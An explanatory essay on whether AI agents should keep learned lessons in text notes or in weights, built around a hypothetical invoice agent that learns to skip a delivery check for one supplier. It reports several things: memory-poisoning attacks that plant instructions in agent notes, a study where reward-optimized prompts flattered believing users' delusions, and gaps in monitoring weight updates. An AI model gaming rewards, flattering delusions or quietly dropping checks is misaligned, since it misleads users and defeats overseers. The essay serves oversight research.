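The best method beat a fixed guess by only seven or eight points. When the category was also new, its lead was about eight points on one model and one on the other. Asking the model directly did worse than picking one of the three answers at random, although the researchers hadn't selected these models for hiding anything. So asking the invoice agent how it has changed probably won't help much. A concrete question, such as what it would do with a $4,600 invoice from Supplier K, might get a better answer because the agent wouldn't have to compare itself with an earlier version.

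In new categories, probes were also right less often on new models (45 to 47% of the time) than on models they had trained on (about 65%). Each update to an agent produces a new model, so a company that retrains its agent every few hours might have to refit its probes each time, or at least check that they still work.

The most promising approach for the Supplier K habit, and one simpler than most of these, is to compare the two checkpoints on the company's own invoices instead of web text. Kocher and colleagues found that the choice of comparison text matters, and that multilingual text revealed habits tied to a particular language. Suppose the company processed 2,400 invoices in April, 120 of them from Supplier K. It could run all 2,400 through both checkpoints, stop each run after the purchase-order match, and compare how likely each checkpoint is to approve the invoice rather than open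 the delivery record.

If run 7 raised the probability of skipping the check from 0.1 to 0.9, the log-odds rose by

ln(0.9 / 0.1) − ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 4.39.

For an invoice that the training didn't affect, the change would be close to zero. The reviewer could sort the invoices by this change and look at the top of the list. If the habit applied only to Supplier K, she would see that supplier's name over and over. She might also see invoices where the agent had learned something useful, such as how to handle a new currency. She would have to tell these apart from the invoices affected by the habit.

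This would give her examples of the habit, and she could work out the rule from them. If all the Supplier K invoices in April were under $5,000, she couldn't tell whether the habit had a limit, but she could make up a few larger ones and run those through both checkpoints too. A habit that affects only a supplier who sent nothing in April wouldn't appear on the list.

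## Can agents learn well enough while keeping their lessons in text?

The invoice company could avoid most of this investigation by never training on the agent's sessions. It would keep every lesson in notes and accept that the agent might learn some things less well. For a job like checking invoices, it would probably lose little. Researchers disagree about harder jobs, especially those that require an agent to master ideas its original training didn't cover.

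### The case for notes

HunterJay, who writes on the forum LessWrong, makes the practical case in *Prosaic Continual Learning* (subtitled *When Memories Get Good*). After each task, the agent writes a few short memories that stay in its context from then on, plus longer documentation that it can look up. As an illustration with made-up numbers, HunterJay takes an agent with a million-token context that needs half of it for the current task. If the agent does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens of memories from each, the other half lasts

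500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

If an agent saved only 1,000 tokens of notes a day in total, a space of 500,000 tokens would last 500 days. By then a better model may be out that can take over the notes and shorten them.

The invoice agent needs even less space. A 50-token note on each of the company's 800 suppliers would take up 40,000 tokens, or 4% of the context, and the agent could look up most of the notes only when it needed them.

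Letta, a company that builds agents with text memory, points out that people can compare versions of a note and restore an earlier one if an update makes the agent worse. Notes also work with other models, so when the invoice company upgrades, it can give the new model the same folder. If the lessons were stored in weights, the company would have to train the new model to carry them over.

HunterJay accepts that notes only supply information and that an agent becomes more intelligent only when the next model arrives. The usefulness of notes also depends on how well a model writes and uses them. In HunterJay's experience, the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up saved notes where they weren't relevant, which resembles the overgeneralization that Liang and colleagues measured.

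### The case for weights

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that notes can support open-ended learning. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes imagines training a model on text with everything related to linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't solve difficult problems that go beyond the textbooks, however long it reasoned.

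The argument rests on the limited number of layers in a transformer. To understand eigenvectors, a student first has to understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. A human student's brain changes as she learns, so the early ideas are familiar by the time she reaches the later ones. The model's weights don't change, so at every token it has to rebuild the whole chain of ideas in a single pass through its layers. Byrnes thinks the model's own notes wouldn't help, because it couldn't follow them any better than it could follow a textbook on the subject.

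One commenter replies that a model could learn to write explanations that its own early layers can use right away, and that training could reward this skill. The commenter also doubts that agents need to learn anything as deep as linear algebra on the job, even to automate AI research, because they already know so much.

Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes also cited reports that models were poor at inventing useful new concepts, but those reports are from before this autumn, and AI has become much better at mathematics since then. Even if Byrnes is right, the argument only weakly supports consolidation as researchers practice it today, because Byrnes expects that language models training on their own output would also fail to get new concepts into their weights. The invoice agent also has no new concept to learn, because it already understands suppliers, delivery records and dollar limits.

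Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, make a narrower argument that they can state mathematically. Suppose an agent works with k basic rules, and the right action depends on how two of them combine. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs. The agent has n solved pairs in its notes and gets all of those right. For any other pair, it has to work out the answer from similar examples, and it succeeds at most a share *a* of the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore at most

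n/N + (1 − n/N) × a.

To reach a target accuracy *t*, it needs at least

n = N × (t − a) / (1 − a)

solved pairs. With 30 invoice rules, there are 435 pairs. If the agent gets 60% of new pairs right and the company wants 90% accuracy overall, the agent needs 327 solved pairs in its notes. With 60 rules it needs 1,328, so doubling the rules roughly quadruples the number. A suitable learner that changes its weights could instead pick up the general pattern behind the combinations. The number of examples it needs would depend on how complicated that pattern is.

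The gap disappears when the model is good at combining rules. If the agent already gets 90% of new pairs right, the formula gives a gap of zero. A note can raise that share by stating the pattern instead of listing examples. The theorem also assumes a learner that suits the problem, and ordinary fine-tuning might not be one.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the two approaches on a leading model with equal computing power. They propose a test in which four agents built on the same model learn from stored episodes, written rules, training, or a mixture of these. The agents would then face new combinations of familiar ideas, with and without their notes. If the agents with fixed weights consistently did as well as the trained ones on these combinations, Xu and colleagues would consider their claim about performance wrong for that field.

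They also point out that text memory has security faults of its own, because an agent can save malicious instructions from outside documents. When each document has a probability *p* of planting such an instruction, the chance of at least one after N documents is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If one invoice in 1,000 planted a note, the 2,400 invoices the company processed in April would have a 91% chance of planting at least one. This assumes that nobody checks or deletes notes. Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit with an attack called MINJA. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which MINJA planted its records 98.2% of the time.

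Text planted by an attacker can't reach the weights unless the company trains on the agent's sessions. If it does, the text can get into the weights, where it may affect more people and be harder to remove. Xu and colleagues therefore don't claim that weights are safer. They recommend keeping raw, personal and temporary information in text, and training only on lessons that have passed separate checks.

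### What happens under equal conditions?

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) is one of the fairest comparisons so far. It tests eight methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model, with the same computing budget for every method within each test.

Two of the methods keep lessons in text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE adds and removes entries in a written playbook. Other methods, including self-distillation and GRPO, change all the weights. Self-distillation trains the model on new material while keeping it close to its previous version, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning.

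| Test | Text methods | Weight methods |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to use tools, then answer financial questions, then biology questions | GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it while learning biology | Self-distillation finished at or above its starting score on all three |
| Learn facts that changed on Wikipedia without disturbing the rest | GEPA learned changed facts best, but its F1 on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | Self-distillation's F1 on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15; GRPO avoided this trade-off but gained only 1.6 points on average |
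| Predict stock movements from company filings, year by year | Both methods got worse at predicting later years | Self-distillation rose to about 62% on later years; GRPO got worse |

No method did well on everything. GEPA could write a new fact into its prompt, but each rewrite risked damaging something else. Self-distillation preserved old skills well, partly because it resists change, but that was a weakness when old facts needed correcting. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, an earlier paper by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), also found that a model could learn three skills in turn through self-distillation, while ordinary fine-tuning quickly lost the earlier ones.

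Harrington and colleagues also tested agents on chains of tasks in an email app, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. A text playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's records raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from zero to 40.0%. Both methods helped, but the models were too different to compare the methods directly.

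Much of GEPA's forgetting came from putting everything in one prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, give the agent a set of prompts instead, each for a certain kind of work, and a model picks one for each task. Before accepting a rewritten prompt, the system tests it on up to 20 recent examples that the old version had learned to handle. It accepts the new version only if

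new score ≥ (1 − ε) × old score,

where ε is 0.1. If the old prompt got all 20 right, the new one must get at least 18. When a rewrite fails, the system looks for another prompt that can absorb the lesson, and creates a new prompt if none can.

On the same sequence of tools, finance and biology tasks, this method finished 7.50 points ahead of GRPO on average. When a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote the prompts, the agent improved by 19.5 points on biology, close to GRPO's 20.6. Its scores on earlier skills fell by 0.3 points, compared with 8.3 for GRPO. It ended with 19 prompts, few enough for a reviewer to read in one sitting.

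This is the strongest evidence so far that text can compete with weights, though GRPO had no help from a stronger model. GRPO is also not the hardest method to beat on this sequence, since Harrington and colleagues found that self-distillation retained its skills best. Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on single tasks. Their prompts scored 72.3% on HotpotQA, against 43.3% for GRPO. On a 30-problem math exam, GRPO led by 38.0% to 36.0%, a difference of less than one problem.

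These tests use short sequences of tasks and mostly small models. None covers months of work by an agent, which is where Byrnes and Xu and colleagues would expect text to do worse than weights.

### Designs between notes and full training

Prompt optimization, the approach behind GEPA, searches for whatever earns the most reward, as reinforcement learning does, but stores the result in English. One model attempts many examples, and another uses the attempts and their scores to rewrite the first model's instructions.

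Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested whether prompt optimization would expose bad habits, using three tasks with flawed rewards. One task rewarded the model for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI, but not those of skeptical users. The optimized prompt explicitly told the model to sort users into skeptics and believers, and what to say to each. When the researchers removed those lines, the behavior stopped. Models trained with reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned sorting users this way in their chains of thought.

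On two of the three tasks, no prompt achieved as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing the optimizer examples from a model already trained on the task narrowed the gap, even when the examples left out that model's reasoning.

The same method might help the finance reviewer recover a lesson from the weights. She could give an optimizer records of checkpoint 7's approvals and see whether it writes an instruction about Supplier K. Biddulph and Carroll suggest using prompt optimization to find out what a trained model has learned, but they tested it on habits they had built rewards to encourage. A narrow habit in a month of ordinary work could be harder to find.

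Optimized prompts can also mislead readers. If a model cheats without being told to, its prompt may not mention the cheating. In some cases, an AI removed the main instruction to cheat but left phrases that still encouraged it. For example, a line recommending jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" still led the model to support users' delusions.

With separable adapters, like the one in ENGRAM, a company can only remove an adapter's lessons all together. If it trained 800 adapters, one per supplier, it could remove Supplier K's lessons and keep the rest. Making many adapters is getting easier. A commenter on Byrnes's post points to Doc-to-LoRA, a Sakana AI system that generates an adapter without a separate round of fine-tuning.

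Sparse memory layers put the separation inside the model. The model has many memory slots but uses only a few at a time, and developers train only the relevant ones. In principle, a company could record which slots changed in run 7 and which ones the agent used when it approved the false bill. An overlap would give investigators a lead, though one slot might hold parts of several lessons. Harrington and colleagues describe this kind of training but didn't test it.

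Cartridges are opaque memories made from known documents. As a transformer processes a document, it stores activations for every token and uses them to process later tokens. A Cartridge is a much smaller set of such activations that developers train to replace the full text, while the main model stays fixed. A reviewer can't read the Cartridge, but she can read its source document and unload the Cartridge if the document is wrong. If developers build each Cartridge from text, they also avoid the long chain of opaque memories that worries Redwood Research.

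In Harrington and colleagues' tests, Cartridges left old knowledge mostly intact but added little, scoring 0.8 points below the untrained model on changed facts. They are therefore better suited to giving an agent efficient access to a long manual than to teaching it a new skill.

A company can also let all the weights change but limit how far the agent's behavior moves from the tested checkpoint. In an untested variation, the trained agent would write its lessons as a short set of general instructions, and the original model would do the work with those instructions in its context. If checkpoint 7 had learned to skip the second check for Supplier K, the original model would not act on that lesson unless checkpoint 7 wrote some version of it into the instructions, where a monitor could read it.

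The designs differ in how people can inspect and undo them:

| Design | Storage | Retrieval | What people can remove | Visible when used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Text | Agent opens a file | One line | Yes, in the log |
| Optimized prompts | Text | Always present, or a model picks one | One line, though its effects may linger | Yes, in the context |
| Cartridges | Activations | System loads one | One document's worth | Only that the system loaded it |
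| Adapters | Added weights | System loads one | One adapter's worth | Only that the system loaded it |
| Sparse memory layers | Slots inside the model | Model picks slots at each token | Possibly some slots | Only if developers record slot use |
| Full training | All weights | None needed | Everything since a checkpoint | No |

A company can combine external memory with training. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) recommend an external memory for fast learning and occasional training to build lasting skills. They argue that an external memory alone either keeps growing or has to compress its contents and lose details. Infrequent training would also give developers more time to test each update. But the external memory in this plan can hold vectors as well as text, so people may not be able to read either part.

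### What would push companies toward weights?

The most obvious reason to move an agent's notes into its weights is cost, because the agent has to process the notes again in each session. Even Letta, whose own business is text memory, expects that companies will eventually distill notes into weights to save money and personalize their agents.

Training also has costs, including testing, storage and keeping a way to undo bad updates. If an update costs U and replaces notes that cost c to read per task, it breaks even after U/c tasks. Suppose, using invented figures, that an update costs as much as processing 500 million tokens and saves the invoice agent 40,000 tokens per invoice. The company would break even after 12,500 invoices, or a little over five months at April's pace. By then it might want a newer model and have to train again. A developer serving 200 such companies with one shared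 model would break even in less than a day.

Companies therefore have more reason to train on lessons that many customers share, as Cursor does, than on private details such as Supplier K's. Processing costs also favor keeping private details in text. Letta points out that systems can reuse their earlier processing of the same text, which makes notes cheaper, and HunterJay suspects that separate weights for each customer would make it harder to process many customers' requests together.

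Companies also have a reason to keep using text because they have already built memory folders, review screens and logs around readable notes. A company that moved to weights would have to replace much of this, so a small gain in performance might not justify the switch. The gain required would grow as companies continue to build on text.

Competition could still push developers to let agents learn in weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can keep training it, with no limit on how far it moves from the version its developer tested. If agents trained this way turned out to be much more capable, developers of closed models would face pressure to relax their own limits. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in weights may be closer than most people assume.

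AI companies may well use agents that store their lessons in weights on their own work first. They have large codebases, plenty of records of their own agents' work, and engineers who can retrain a model often. Internal use also avoids a risk that Letta raises, that training one model on many customers' data could leak private information between customers. If companies do start with internal use, people outside them would have little chance of noticing.

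### What a disclosure rule would cover

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would give outsiders some of this information. It would apply to every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. AI companies would do the following:

- report how much hidden reasoning their models' designs allow, using opaque serial depth or a similar measure, and whether their agents exchange information or share memories in a form people can't read;
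- publish evidence about how well people can monitor the models, and let outside experts run their own tests, for example every six months;
- publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability when they choose a design.

Outside evaluators could check the reports by interviewing employees, without seeing the designs, and employees would have a way to report false statements to them. As another measure, Redwood Research suggests comparing how well models perform with and without a chain of thought. If a new method greatly improved performance without one but barely improved overall performance, it might be allowing more hidden reasoning.

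The proposal doesn't mention weight updates after deployment. Training between sessions doesn't change opaque serial depth, so the reports could miss much of what an agent learns that way. The question about shared memories would cover a store of vectors, but not a lesson that thousands of copies of an agent share through their weights. A general test of performance without a chain of thought wouldn't include Supplier K.

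The monitorability tests could catch some effects, because companies would have to report how the results vary with training methods. But if a company updated its model every five hours, it would produce about 876 versions between six-month reports.

Companies could close most of the gap by answering a few more questions. They could report whether a model's weights change after release, how often, and on whose sessions they train it, as well as whether they keep the notes and examples behind each update and can undo one. Cursor has published how often it retrains Composer, what data it uses and how it tests each version, so at least some companies could answer these questions without losing much.
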